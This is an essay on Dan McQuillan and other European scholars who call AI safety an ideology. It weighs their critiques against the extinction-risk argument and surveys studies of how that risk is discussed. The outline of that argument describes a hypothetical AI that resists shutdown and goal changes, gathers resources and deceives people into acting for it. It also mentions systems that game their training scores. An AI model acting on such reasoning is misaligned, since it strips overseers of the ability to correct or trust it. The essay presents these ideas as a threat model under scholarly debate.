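# Dan McQuillan and the European critics who read AI safety as ideology

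## Dan McQuillan, AI safety and the charge of ideology

Dan McQuillan is a scholar of artificial intelligence at Goldsmiths, University of London. He argues that talk of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in most domains, hides the harm AI already does and serves the people who build it. In *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, an essay for a sociology magazine, McQuillan (2023) called public discussion of AI a "smokescreen" and wrote that the real danger was the technology's appeal to desperate governments.

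McQuillan criticises AI safety, the research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from AI, which in this debate mostly means harm from very capable future systems. Other scholars and organisations in Europe have criticised it on related grounds, some through political argument and some by studying texts, audiences and funding. The most serious charge is that AI safety is ideology. Judging that charge requires knowing what AI safety researchers claim and what calling their claims ideology adds to calling them wrong.

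### From particle physics to critical AI

McQuillan has a physics degree from Oxford and a doctorate in experimental particle physics from Imperial College London, according to *Resisting AI*, Goldsmiths' notice of his book. He then worked with people with learning disabilities and as a mental health advocate, and founded Multikulti, a multilingual website for asylum seekers and refugees. According to *Dan McQuillan*, an entry in the arts and humanities wiki Monoskop, he started at Amnesty International as global web manager, set up a directorate for electronic communications and headed the organisation's first delegation to the UN's Internet Governance Forum. He also held a digital post in Britain's National Health Service. In 2008 he co-founded Social Innovation Camp, where participants had 48 hours to build a web tool to address a social problem.

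He knows statistics first-hand and once ran events on the premise that software could do some good, so technophobia is a poor explanation of his views.

Goldsmiths' *People in the School of Computing* lists Dan McQuillan as Senior Lecturer in Critical AI. His staff page, *Dr Dan McQuillan*, lists him as co-lead for AI at the ESRC Centre for Sociodigital Futures and says he gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models in 2023. His book *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* was published in 2022. Much of his writing since 2025 concerns decomputing, his programme of scaling computing back and placing technology under collective control.

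He also helps to run the Critical AI Network, a group based at Goldsmiths' Centre for Philosophy and Critical Thought. Goldsmiths' *How do we break something that is already broken?* (2026), the invitation to the network's first online assembly in May 2026, starts from the premise that "AI is a broken technology". The network also runs a 2026-27 seminar, "Yet Another Machine for Producing Gods", which pairs technical documents on AI with texts from critical philosophy. The Centre's programme, *CPCT Research Seminar 2026-27* (2026), lists McQuillan for the session on scale on 11 November 2026. The technical reading for that session is a white paper by the research group Epoch AI on the growth of AI's demand for electricity.

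The network's premise that AI is broken chiefly means that AI cannot deliver the social benefits its owners promise. A technology could fail at that and still have the formidable capabilities that AI safety researchers worry about.

### The argument for extinction risk

AI safety has no agreed definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a broad one that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They also show that people in the field often speak and act as if only catastrophes from future systems counted. McQuillan and his fellow critics target this narrower conception. Its central concern is existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

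The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives a compact version of the case. With its supporting ideas written out as steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. People can build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for gaining power, and they may do so before long.
2. Intelligence does not bring good aims with it. Almost any final goal is compatible with almost any level of ability, so without great care on its makers' part the machine may pursue something they never intended.
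3. Whatever its goal, the machine will do better at reaching it if it stays switched on, gathers resources and prevents anyone from changing that goal.
4. Such a machine would come into conflict with humanity, and humanity could lose control for good or die out.

Philosophers call the claim in step 2 the orthogonality thesis and the claim in step 3 instrumental convergence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes 14 chains like this one from 12 speakers. It also includes a shorter argument from four speakers who hold that a large enough gap in intelligence makes control impossible, whatever the machine's goals.

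For step 1, Häggström points out that evolution produced human intelligence by crude local search, and that it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible design. He is more tentative about timing. The most ambitious forecast of 2020 had a median about three decades away, and by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. For step 2, researchers cite small failures in existing systems. Some programs find a way to score well without doing the task, and others learn a goal that matches their makers' wishes in training but departs from them elsewhere. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for a trivial goal is wrong. Häggström replies that this conflates facts and values, since a machine could understand human morality and still not care about it.

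Two popular objections, that machines are not conscious and that they have no bodies, do not affect the argument. Its steps concern what the machine does, whether or not it feels anything, and the machine does not need a robot body if it can persuade or deceive people into acting for it.

A better target for criticism is the step from possible goals to likely ones. *Why They Disagree* sets out a version of the argument in which one premise is that most possible goal structures have no place for humans. That may well be true, but nobody can tell from a count of possible goals which ones training will produce. Much technical research on AI safety is an attempt to find out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or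 that it posed none.

People inside the industry have since become much blunter. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (Open Humanities, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, put the chance of such an outcome within ten years above 10 per cent. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and critics are suspicious because the people making them are so close to the technology.

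### Longtermism and effective altruism

Critics often treat AI safety as a branch of longtermism and effective altruism. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and calculation, where money and effort do the most good. AI safety has drawn arguments, staff and donors from both.

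In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp criticise how longtermists set priorities. Longtermists multiply the chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, so even a 1 per cent chance outweighs any benefit confined to the present. Müller and Spielkamp object partly because the 1 per cent is a guess and partly because the calculation cannot include human rights.

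But none of the four steps mentions future generations. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Many people who worry about AI are neither longtermists nor effective altruists, and they need not be. Häggström would drop the label "long-term" for these risks, because he thinks it is confusing to apply it to something many experts expect within the decade. Refuting longtermism would therefore change how much weight extinction risk gets against other problems, but not how probable extinction is.

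### Two senses of ideology

In its neutral sense, an ideology is any system of political ideas, such as liberalism or socialism. Calling AI safety an ideology in this sense means only that the people in it share some assumptions about technology, government and what matters, and few of them would have much reason to object.

In the critical sense, which comes from Marx and his successors, ideology means ideas that help keep a social order in place by misrepresenting it, whether or not the people who hold them are sincere. For example, a nineteenth-century mill owner might sincerely believe that the poor are poor because they are idle. His belief would still misrepresent why his workers are hungry and make low wages easier to defend.

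Under this definition, a critic who calls a belief ideological has to argue both that it is useful to the powerful and that it misleads. Usefulness alone is not enough, since plenty of true beliefs are useful in this way. A belief can mislead without being false, for instance by fixing attention on one danger so firmly that people overlook others. McQuillan's word "smokescreen" fits that pattern, and whether AI safety has this effect is partly an empirical question about what people pay attention to.

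Some critical theorists go further and look for domination in the technology itself as well as in what people say about it. Aradau and Bunz (2022) recall Herbert Marcuse's view that interests of domination "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus" rather than being added later from outside. McQuillan is one of these theorists. According to Goldsmiths' *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary*, he said at a panel on the documentary *The Ghost in the Machine* that "the problem is AI itself", as its makers build and deploy it.

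The European critics also draw on science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how scientific knowledge and technology are made. An STS researcher might ask how a laboratory result comes to count as a fact, who sits on the committee that writes a technical standard, or why one forecast reaches ministers while another stays in a journal. Many in the field follow a rule of symmetry, which is to explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way, without first deciding which are true. The rule is sensible for historians and sociologists, and it means that an STS account of how belief in existential risk spread is compatible with that belief being correct.

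### Three charges against a risk claim

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof will leak by winter. She might dispute his claim by saying the roof is sound, dispute his evidence by saying he only glanced at it from the street, or point out that he would get the repair job. All three replies can be fair, and none entails another. The roof may leak even if he barely looked at it, and his warning may be accurate even if he profits from it.

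If she concludes that the roof is sound merely because the man sells roofs, she commits the genetic fallacy, which is treating a claim as true or false merely because of where it came from. She would also commit it if she trusted the roof merely because her father built it. Philosophers disagree about how much a claim's origin may count when it isn't the only reason for a conclusion, but inspecting the roof would help in either case.

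Writers on AI often run the three charges together.

| Charge | What the critic asserts | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | AI will not cause extinction | Facts about AI, its limits and the means of control |
| The claim has poor support | The arguments and evidence do not justify the confidence | The premises, the inferences and the quality of the data |
| The claim serves an interest | Someone gains money, power or reprieve from it | Funding, lobbying, and effects on audiences and laws |

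An article in Scientific American makes all three charges in one sentence, calling company research "pseudoscientific", saying it will "misdirect" regulators' attention, and describing the scenarios as "imaginary". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the arguments for doomsday are unsound and that they help the leading laboratories to recruit. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk*, quote the two remarks as parts of a single thought. He may be right on both counts, but the arguments would help recruitment just as much if they were sound.

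McQuillan also makes two separate claims in the 2023 essay. He denies that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, is on the way to a "civilisation-threatening superintelligence", and he says that the fear of one "sucks attention from everyday harms". Someone could accept his claim about the public's attention while thinking his prediction about the technology badly mistaken.

By contrast, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* addresses the argument for AI risk on its merits. It argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely because such a system would run into many physical limits and researchers would have several natural points at which to intervene. A defender of the four steps can answer directly with another argument about AI, that a capable system would get around the limits or hide its aims from researchers at those points.

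The charge of interest has a milder and a stronger form. Müller and Spielkamp write that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses" on risks that do not threaten companies' business models, which identifies who benefits without making a claim about motives. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* suggests something deliberate. It draws a comparison with Elon Musk, whom it accuses of promoting an imaginary transport system to block a real railway. Intent is much harder to prove than benefit, and the charge of ideology does not require it. When Coxon resigned, he insisted that the fear among AI builders was "not a marketing stunt", in a statement reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If he is right, the accusation of lying fails, but the charge of ideology can still hold because it also covers sincere beliefs, such as the mill owner's.

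### Critics without a school

The European critics do not form a school, and they differ over which of these charges they make. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argues from her discipline. In *Critical AI*, a collection of resources on her website, she endorses the view that only circular reasoning and anthropomorphism make human-like AI seem a sensible or possible goal. If she is right, the case for extinction risk is weakened at step 1, regardless of who funds AI safety. Gray (2026), in *critical ai practices*, is more open to AI than McQuillan, and asks how decolonial, feminist and Indigenous scholarship might inform ways of engaging with it differently as well as ways of refusing it.

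Other European writers allow that the danger may be real. Müller and Spielkamp say that their organisation takes long-term risks seriously, and they accept that future people matter. But they reject the mathematics that longtermists base on that idea, and the assumption that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone decides. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *Expert Comment* that the companies' own warnings give the public a reason to demand more from them than promises of economic growth. Häggström, who works in Gothenburg, defends the extinction argument and complains that its critics rarely try to refute it.

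## McQuillan's argument from how AI works to what AI safety serves

McQuillan makes little attempt to refute the extinction argument. In the introduction to *Resisting AI*, he names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as people who take a superintelligent apocalypse seriously. He agrees that AI is important but doesn't pursue their reasons for thinking so. His own argument starts with the mathematics of machine learning and ends with the state's power over life and death, and what he says about AI safety makes little sense without it.

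### From a loss function to necropolitics

The book mostly concerns deep learning, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a set of examples. A welfare office that wants to find fraud, for example, might train a model on the files of past claimants, each of which records whether an investigator found a breach of the rules. The model gives every claimant a score, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from the recorded outcomes. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce that difference. If the model also does well on files it has not seen, the office can use it on new claimants.

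McQuillan (2021), in *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid*, a chapter that anticipates much of the book, objects that such a model predicts without explaining. It may detect that late forms correlate with fraud, but nobody learns why the forms are late. The office also can't optimise what it wants, only a recorded proxy for it. Here the proxy is the findings of earlier investigators, which reflect any prejudice in their choice of whom to investigate.

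The model then sorts people by putting a claimant in a class with others whose recorded attributes resemble hers. This may help an institution that deals with thousands of people at a distance, but McQuillan writes that it "is not about you at all". He does not object to ranking the ways a bridge might fail, but he worries that institutions already rank people by class and race, and that a technique built for ranking strengthens the habit.

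Sorting also strips away context, because everything the model uses has to become a number. One of his best examples is NarxCare, a database that scores American patients on their risk of misusing opioids. McQuillan (2022), in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, an extract adapted from the book, reports that the system counted drugs prescribed for sick pets as the owner's, because vets write those prescriptions in the owner's name. A pharmacist could have caught the mistake by asking the patient, but hospitals and doctors went on to refuse painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis.

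McQuillan uses the philosopher Hannah Arendt's term "thoughtlessness", meaning an inability to question instructions or reflect on their consequences, to explain why nobody asks questions. A clerk who receives an opaque score has no grounds to dispute it, and the score looks like a fact. AI therefore worsens the thoughtlessness that already exists in bureaucracies.

McQuillan then turns to the legal idea of a state of exception, the suspension of the law in an emergency, as in martial law. He thinks AI creates partial states of exception, in which a person loses a particular right when her score crosses a threshold, perhaps without knowing it and with nobody to appeal to. His prototype is the no-fly list. According to a leaked American guide to the list, suspicion does not require concrete facts. McQuillan expects AI to supply suspicions based on correlation.

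The last step in McQuillan's argument is necropolitics, the Cameroonian theorist Achille Mbembe's term for the power to dictate who may live and who must die. McQuillan mostly has neglect in mind. A government short of money uses scores to decide whose housing or treatment to withhold, and many small refusals shorten some people's lives. He denies that AI is fascist, but argues that in a severe crisis it would make fascistic solutions easier for elites to adopt, because systems for treating some people as disposable would already be in use.

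The argument becomes more speculative as it goes. Anyone can check whether a model uses a crude stand-in or ignores a dog, but governments have yet to make the political choices that will determine whether they use such models to ration survival.

His remedy is people's councils, which are assemblies in workplaces and communities that make decisions directly and form federations. Wherever someone offers AI as a solution, a council would ask what people could do together instead. In the 2021 chapter he suggests that a state should spend money on reducing poverty and treating addiction rather than on predicting which parents will abuse their children, since poverty and drug abuse are highly correlated with child abuse. The suggestion is sensible, but it also relies on a correlation, and he complains in the same chapter that AI's users forget that correlation is not causation.

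### The apparatus

McQuillan takes his general account of AI from the feminist philosopher Karen Barad. Barad starts from Niels Bohr's view that a quantum object has no definite properties apart from the experiment that measures it. One arrangement of instruments makes some properties definite and excludes others. Barad combines this with Michel Foucault's idea that buildings, administrative routines and bodies of knowledge together produce kinds of people, such as the delinquent or the patient. Barad uses "apparatus" to mean an arrangement of things and meanings that draws boundaries in the world while measuring it.

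For McQuillan, AI is an apparatus of technology, institutions and ideology. In the 2023 essay, McQuillan writes that it "helps to produce the world that it claims to represent". For example, suppose two districts have equal numbers of welfare claimants, and 5 per cent of claimants in each break the rules. The welfare office investigates 900 people in the first district and 100 in the second, so it finds 45 cases in one and 5 in the other. A model trained on these records that treats everyone else as innocent will rate the first district nine times worse. Its predictions will send investigators back there, where they will find more cases that seem to confirm the rating.

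This loop can be explained without quantum mechanics. McQuillan calls Bohr's point "an irrefutable experimental result", but experiments confirm the predictions of quantum theory, while physicists still argue over Bohr's interpretation. Neither the predictions nor the interpretation has any bearing on a welfare office. The office could also break the loop by training the model only on people it had investigated, and the model would then estimate 5 per cent in both districts. But someone has to make that choice, and McQuillan is right that who sets up the system is a question of power.

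### Rotterdam and Robodebt

In late 2023 McQuillan wrote a post calling AI "Thatcherism in computational form". Belshaw, in *A vector for deciding who is disposable*, quotes the post's main evidence, that cases "from Australia to the Netherlands" had proven that "unleashing machine learning in welfare systems amplifies injustice".

The Dutch city of Rotterdam, for example, scored welfare recipients on their risk of breaking the rules, using a machine learning model trained on its own past investigations. The inputs included age, sex and command of Dutch. The case includes nearly every early step of McQuillan's argument: a stand-in for fraud, a class of similar people, missing context and officials who had trouble explaining the score. But the city suspended the model in 2021 after outside reviewers criticised it, which is a difficulty for his view that regulation and reform have little effect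 on such systems.

Australia's best-known case is Robodebt, a scheme of the later 2010s for recovering supposed overpayments, which did not use machine learning to calculate them. The government took a person's yearly income from the tax office and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. A woman might earn $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, or $2,000 a fortnight, and claim benefits while unemployed for the other 13. The rules assessed each fortnight separately, so she was entitled to the benefits. Averaging made it look as if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she claimed, and the scheme treated her lawful benefits as a debt. People then had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt raised in this way was invalid.

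McQuillan partly answers this in the introduction to *Resisting AI*, where he says that some of his case studies concern "precursor algorithmic systems" rather than machine learning, because he wants to stop dangerous tendencies before they mature. Robodebt does support what he says about austerity and thoughtlessness. It shows a government automating accusations under pressure to save money, and it is a very clear example of removing context, since averaging wages deletes the dates on which they arrived.

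Robodebt cannot support McQuillan's more distinctive thesis, that political effects arise from "resonances" between the technical details of AI and the society around it. The scheme used long division, so a ban on machine learning would not have affected it. Part of his pandemic evidence has the same problem. For example, people wrote the British guidelines that classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as "frail" and gave them lower priority for ventilators. If "AI" covers institutions and ideology as well as technology, almost any cruel bureaucracy can count as evidence against it, and it becomes hard to say what deep learning contributed.

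### What he says about existential risk

McQuillan's reading of AI safety is spread across works on other subjects. In the earliest, *Non-Fascist AI*, McQuillan (2019) remarks that AI as it really exists is not "a post-human intelligence with its own agenda". He gives the fullest account in the June 2023 essay, where the smokescreen hides both the effects of existing AI and "the disturbing politics it incubates". He wants to stop the far right from converging with a Silicon Valley that longtermism helps to justify. On this reading, AI safety is part of the outlook of a dangerous elite and also draws attention away from everyday harms. Other researchers have tried to measure this diversion of attention.

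McQuillan supports the charge with a history of the idea of intelligence. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, the Victorian scientists who developed regression and correlation, were eugenicists. IQ testing ranked people on a single scale, and states used such rankings to justify forced sterilisation. McQuillan argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to understand anything a human can, inherits this scale. In the 2022 extract he calls the concept "inseparable from historical efforts to rationalize racial superiority".

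The history of the statistics is sound, but it doesn't justify the word "inseparable." The extinction argument depends on machines outdoing people at particular kinds of thinking, such as planning or persuasion, not on ranking people by worth. McQuillan also uses the same statistics himself. His figure of 120,000 excess deaths linked to British austerity is an estimate that depends on a model of how many deaths to expect. Whether a eugenic ancestry can discredit a present claim at all is a separate, logical question.

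According to Goldsmiths, Valerie Veatch's 2026 documentary *Ghost in the Machine* draws on interviews with over 40 experts and traces a line of descent from the eugenicists to "AI safety gurus", as well as to Silicon Valley founders and billionaire funders. In the same account, McQuillan himself speaks only of AI leaders in general. He says they have replaced the language of heredity with that of optimisation and risk scoring, and that the link to eugenics "is not metaphorical".

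He also accuses the industry there of the "recuperation of resistance", a charge missing from the 2023 essay. He means that the industry absorbs criticism, presents itself as responsible or safety-conscious, and keeps expanding. He says calls for ethical AI and better safeguards are "comforting narratives" that help it do so. This fits awkwardly with the smokescreen charge, which implies that companies created the distraction themselves. Companies can only recuperate opposition that was real to begin with, so if the newer charge is correct, at least some of the people who warned about AI were genuine opponents whose warnings companies later used.

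In the 2022 extract, McQuillan applies the concept of securitisation to the treatment of people whom algorithms flag as risky. The term comes from international relations and describes how politicians present something as a threat to a society's existence so that the public accepts measures it would normally refuse. McQuillan could have applied it to existential risk too, but in these works he does not. It would fit a government that used fear of superintelligence to justify secrecy or a monopoly for a few approved companies. He would not need to show that the threat was imaginary, since states can abuse real emergencies too.

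In his 2023 essay, McQuillan gives more weight to the knowledge of the marginalised people whose lives AI most affects than to that of the field's "godfathers". This is good advice for a welfare model, since people it has wrongly flagged know things about it that its designers do not. The advice helps much less with systems that nobody has yet built or lived under.

### The technical claims in 2026

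McQuillan claims that AI serves austerity and concentrates power, and that the people it affects should control it. These claims are political, but he also relies on technical claims when he dismisses superintelligence. In the 2023 essay he wrote that people must understand the machinery before they can realise that nothing in it "even borders on" intelligence. That February, McQuillan (2023) had described ChatGPT on his publisher's website as a "bullshit generator" and "a computational guessing game". He reasoned that a language model learns by predicting missing words, with no grasp of causes or meanings.

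By the end of 2026 AI had proved too much mathematics for this to hold up. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July a counterexample found with the model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, as Matemáticas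 y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

"Guessing missing words" may fairly describe much of a model's training, but it was never a limit on what the trained model could do. McQuillan could still withhold the word "intelligence" from a machine that settles famous conjectures, but that choice would have no bearing on the machine's capabilities, which are what the extinction argument is about. These proofs remove the reason he gave for thinking the whole subject was science fiction, though none of them shows that AI could or would seize power.

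In *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, the abstract of a March 2026 talk, McQuillan still calls AI "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims". He is wrong if those claims include original research. But proving theorems is irrelevant to promises to solve climate change and inequality, where the obstacles are largely political. A more modest version would be that AI is unreliable, since a system that can settle a conjecture may still be a poor choice for processing benefit claims. The autumn 2026 seminar programme of the Centre for Philosophy and Critical Thought, Goldsmiths, has a block headed "AI Does Not Work", and one of its readings is a technical paper on how reliable AI agents are.

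The sociologist Mark Carrigan saw the danger in this kind of argument early. In *Against Dan McQuillan’s AI realism and for Holly Lewis’s AI realism* (2024), he wrote that he struggled to see how critics could keep explaining away what these systems do without ending up in "anti-empiricism". He wanted them to stop inverting the hype "as a matter of principle", but not to accept it.

Much of McQuillan's case about harm holds without the technical claim. A claimant flagged by an accurate model still needs a hearing, and officials have even more reason to defer to a model that is usually right. Concentrated ownership matters more if the technology works. His point about missing context is weaker against a system that can read claimants' letters and ask about their circumstances, though an agency could still choose not to let it ask. The charge that talk of extinction distracts people also holds,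 because real dangers can distract people too. His dismissal of superintelligence depends on the technical claim, so without it he would need a new argument, perhaps about physical limits or control.

### What the reviewers objected to

Carrigan had already reviewed the book with Milan Stürmer for the LSE Review of Books, which introduced the review by saying that the book lacked detailed technical analysis to support its claims about social impacts. The review itself is more favourable and more precise than that. Stürmer and Carrigan praise McQuillan's "brilliantly clear explanations" of machine learning but complain that these connect too little with his politics. They think most of his case is the familiar anti-fascist critique of bureaucracy, which leaves the link between AI and fascism "tenuous". The Robodebt case supports their criticism. They also find his alternatives nebulous and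 his advice, which they summarise as "Don't do it", possibly right but intellectually unsatisfying.

Nathan Schneider of the University of Colorado Boulder doubts McQuillan's remedy. He calls the recent record of popular assemblies "tragically meager" and observes that the American screenwriters' strike, the nearest thing to a victory over corporate AI, was the work of an ordinary trade union. He suspects that many people who use chatbots for play or invention will not recognise themselves in an account of dehumanising necropolitics. Florencio Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), of the University of Málaga, calls the book "almost encyclopedic" but thinks it wrong to dismiss European data protection law. He points out that fear of litigation under that law had helped keep Meta from launching its Threads platform in the EU.

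An interview run by McQuillan's publisher partly answers the complaint about vagueness. In it, Megson-Smith reports that the book "isn't a programme or a manifesto" and that McQuillan hopes it will give people a language for their misgivings. McQuillan later wrote *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, an essay on the cuts that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency made to the American state. There he proposes that councils could grow out of union branches, parent-teacher associations or activist groups, which at least gives Schneider's unions a role.

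### Decomputing

The same essay defines decomputing as a combination of degrowth, the movement for economies that do not depend on endless expansion, and political control over technology. McQuillan was using the word by June 2024, when he told a workshop in Malmö that it was "a logic for resisting datacentres", according to HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024). He argues that because AI depends on scale, people can resist it where it needs land, electricity and water. He borrows the idea of conviviality from the social critic Ivan Illich to judge which technologies should be kept. A council would ask how each tool affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things.

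McQuillan's two 2026 preprints treat AI as a symptom of a collapsing political order. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* argues that the liberal push for "digital sovereignty" ends up helping technofascism. *Beyond AI*, published that September, looks to largely forgotten British cybernetics for ways to run critical infrastructure after existing systems fail. Neither abstract mentions superintelligence. But the most powerful AI systems need enormous data centres, so a movement that stopped data centre construction would also slow the development of the systems that AI safety researchers fear.

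## European studies of how existential risk is argued and received

McQuillan rarely discusses what people who fear extinction have written. Other researchers in Europe have read that literature closely, and two political scientists in Zurich have tested how headlines about extinction affect readers. Close reading can show that writers leave an assumption undefended, but not that the assumption is false or has swayed anybody.

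### What 81 papers take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who work in Fribourg and Karlsruhe, studied what makes an AI beyond human control seem plausible in academic writing. In September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They got 233 results, removed 45 duplicates, and excluded 78 articles based on their abstracts and another 29 on closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 articles, using a coding sheet that covered how the article defines AI and risk, how it treats time and probability, and what it says about the money, materials and institutions that AI depends on.

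Many of the articles treat AI as a competitor that beats people at one contest after another, and infer general ability from wins at games and benchmarks. Many put a number on the chance or the date of a catastrophe, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesswork look precise. A considerable share tie the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar inner state. Almost none discuss the chips, electricity, investors and governments that AI needs to advance.

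Harvey, one author in the collection, expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Another, Saavedra-Rivano, divides the future into the time before machines acquire self-consciousness and the time after. Both accounts depend on computation giving rise to an inner life. Bareis and colleagues reply that nobody has made clear how something of a different quality could emerge from "more of the same". Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether this is possible, so an author who relies on the idea should defend it.

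The usual argument for extinction risk does not need consciousness, however. A chess program protects its king without dreading defeat. Without consciousness, Harvey's machine has no motive, but Häggström's version of the argument is unaffected. Bareis and colleagues have therefore found a real weakness in part of the academic literature, but not in the better versions of the argument.

Their complaint about material conditions matters more. Anyone who extrapolates from past growth in AI's abilities also assumes that investors will keep paying for bigger data centres and that chipmakers can supply them. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions in the collection, argues that hardware is improving more slowly and that research yields less for the same effort. AI's progress since he wrote shows little sign of a general slowdown, but it is fair of him to ask for an account of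 the inputs. They affect whether people can build a vastly superior machine, which is the argument's first step, and especially whether they may do so soon.

The review has two limits. Bareis and colleagues report how common each assumption is with phrases such as "many" and "a considerable proportion", so a reader cannot tell whether consciousness appears in 20 articles or 50 without checking the articles, which they list in full. They also chose indexed journals in the hope of finding the most rigorous arguments, although they say blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They acknowledge that the best statements of the case and the best criticisms of it may lie outside the collection.

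Their conclusion goes further than this method allows. They call the predicted futures "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have, rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. But a poorly supported claim may still be true, and whether poor support should make anyone less worried is a separate logical question.

### The same questions put to the critics

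Bareis and colleagues also say that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen's ties to the American vice-president, JD Vance, have helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking. Andreessen is an odd choice, since his manifesto treats talk of existential risk as an enemy of progress. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) classify him more convincingly by separating accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, from people who fear extinction. They also examine critical AI scholars as a separate group.

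Oldenburg works in Copenhagen and Papyshev in Hong Kong. They use the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, which the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff defines as a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions support and that science and technology are supposed to make possible. They chose one text for each group and asked the same questions of all three. The texts were *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction; Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a well-known critical organisation.

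| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Survival comes first, because a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity | Growth and technology bring abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Safety, under global coordination | Free markets, led by people who build things | Care, shared authority and the right to refuse a system |
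| Role of science and technology | A source of progress that could escape human direction | The engine of material and moral progress | A political practice that should follow community needs |
| Determinism or agency | Catastrophe, unless governments act together | Prosperity, unless regulators get in the way | Deeper inequality, unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups are determinists. Each describes a single future that will arrive unless people adopt its remedy, and so narrows the choices governments consider. Their analysis usefully includes critics of AI, who more often analyse the claims of others. McQuillan's argument has the same form as DAIR's, since he expects AI to serve austerity and authoritarian politics unless people organise against it.

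But "determinism" is too strong a word. The three texts all make a conditional prediction, which can be right, and propose a drastic remedy. A dentist who says that a tooth will rot unless she fills it is making the same kind of prediction, and she is not a fatalist. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development, which would be pointless if nobody could choose to use it.

The analysis also rests on only three texts, which can show that a way of thinking exists but not how many people in each group hold it. All three come from American authors or organisations, and they are different sorts of document. DAIR's is largely about how to do research well, including paying participants, so a reader would not expect it to contain a forecast. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot and say that they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

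They recommend what they call pragmatic governance, in which officials record the harm that AI does, try rules on a small scale and revise them. They acknowledge that nobody can revise a rule after extinction, but they reply that regulators of nuclear power learned from accidents and near misses, and that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. They leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds, and it fails if people cannot recover from the first serious loss of control.

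### Critics who would keep AI and govern it

AlgorithmWatch's position paper of September 2025, which Michele Loi wrote with Müller and Spielkamp, is similarly practical. They object both to longtermist arithmetic and to treating superintelligence as inevitable. In their view, officials who assume it is coming stop asking which AI systems people want and ask only how to align superintelligence. Every other policy then has to accommodate something that voters could have decided.

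Müller and Spielkamp also distinguish the probability of a coin landing heads, which anyone can check by tossing it, from a probability that comes from polling experts about something that has never happened. This is a fair warning about precision, but people still have to judge unprecedented dangers, as Müller and Spielkamp do themselves. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, that weakened democracies could fail to cooperate, and that governments could then be unable to deal with existential threats. They call this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and that comparison is also a subjective probability, though without a number. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a strong reason to defend human rights now.

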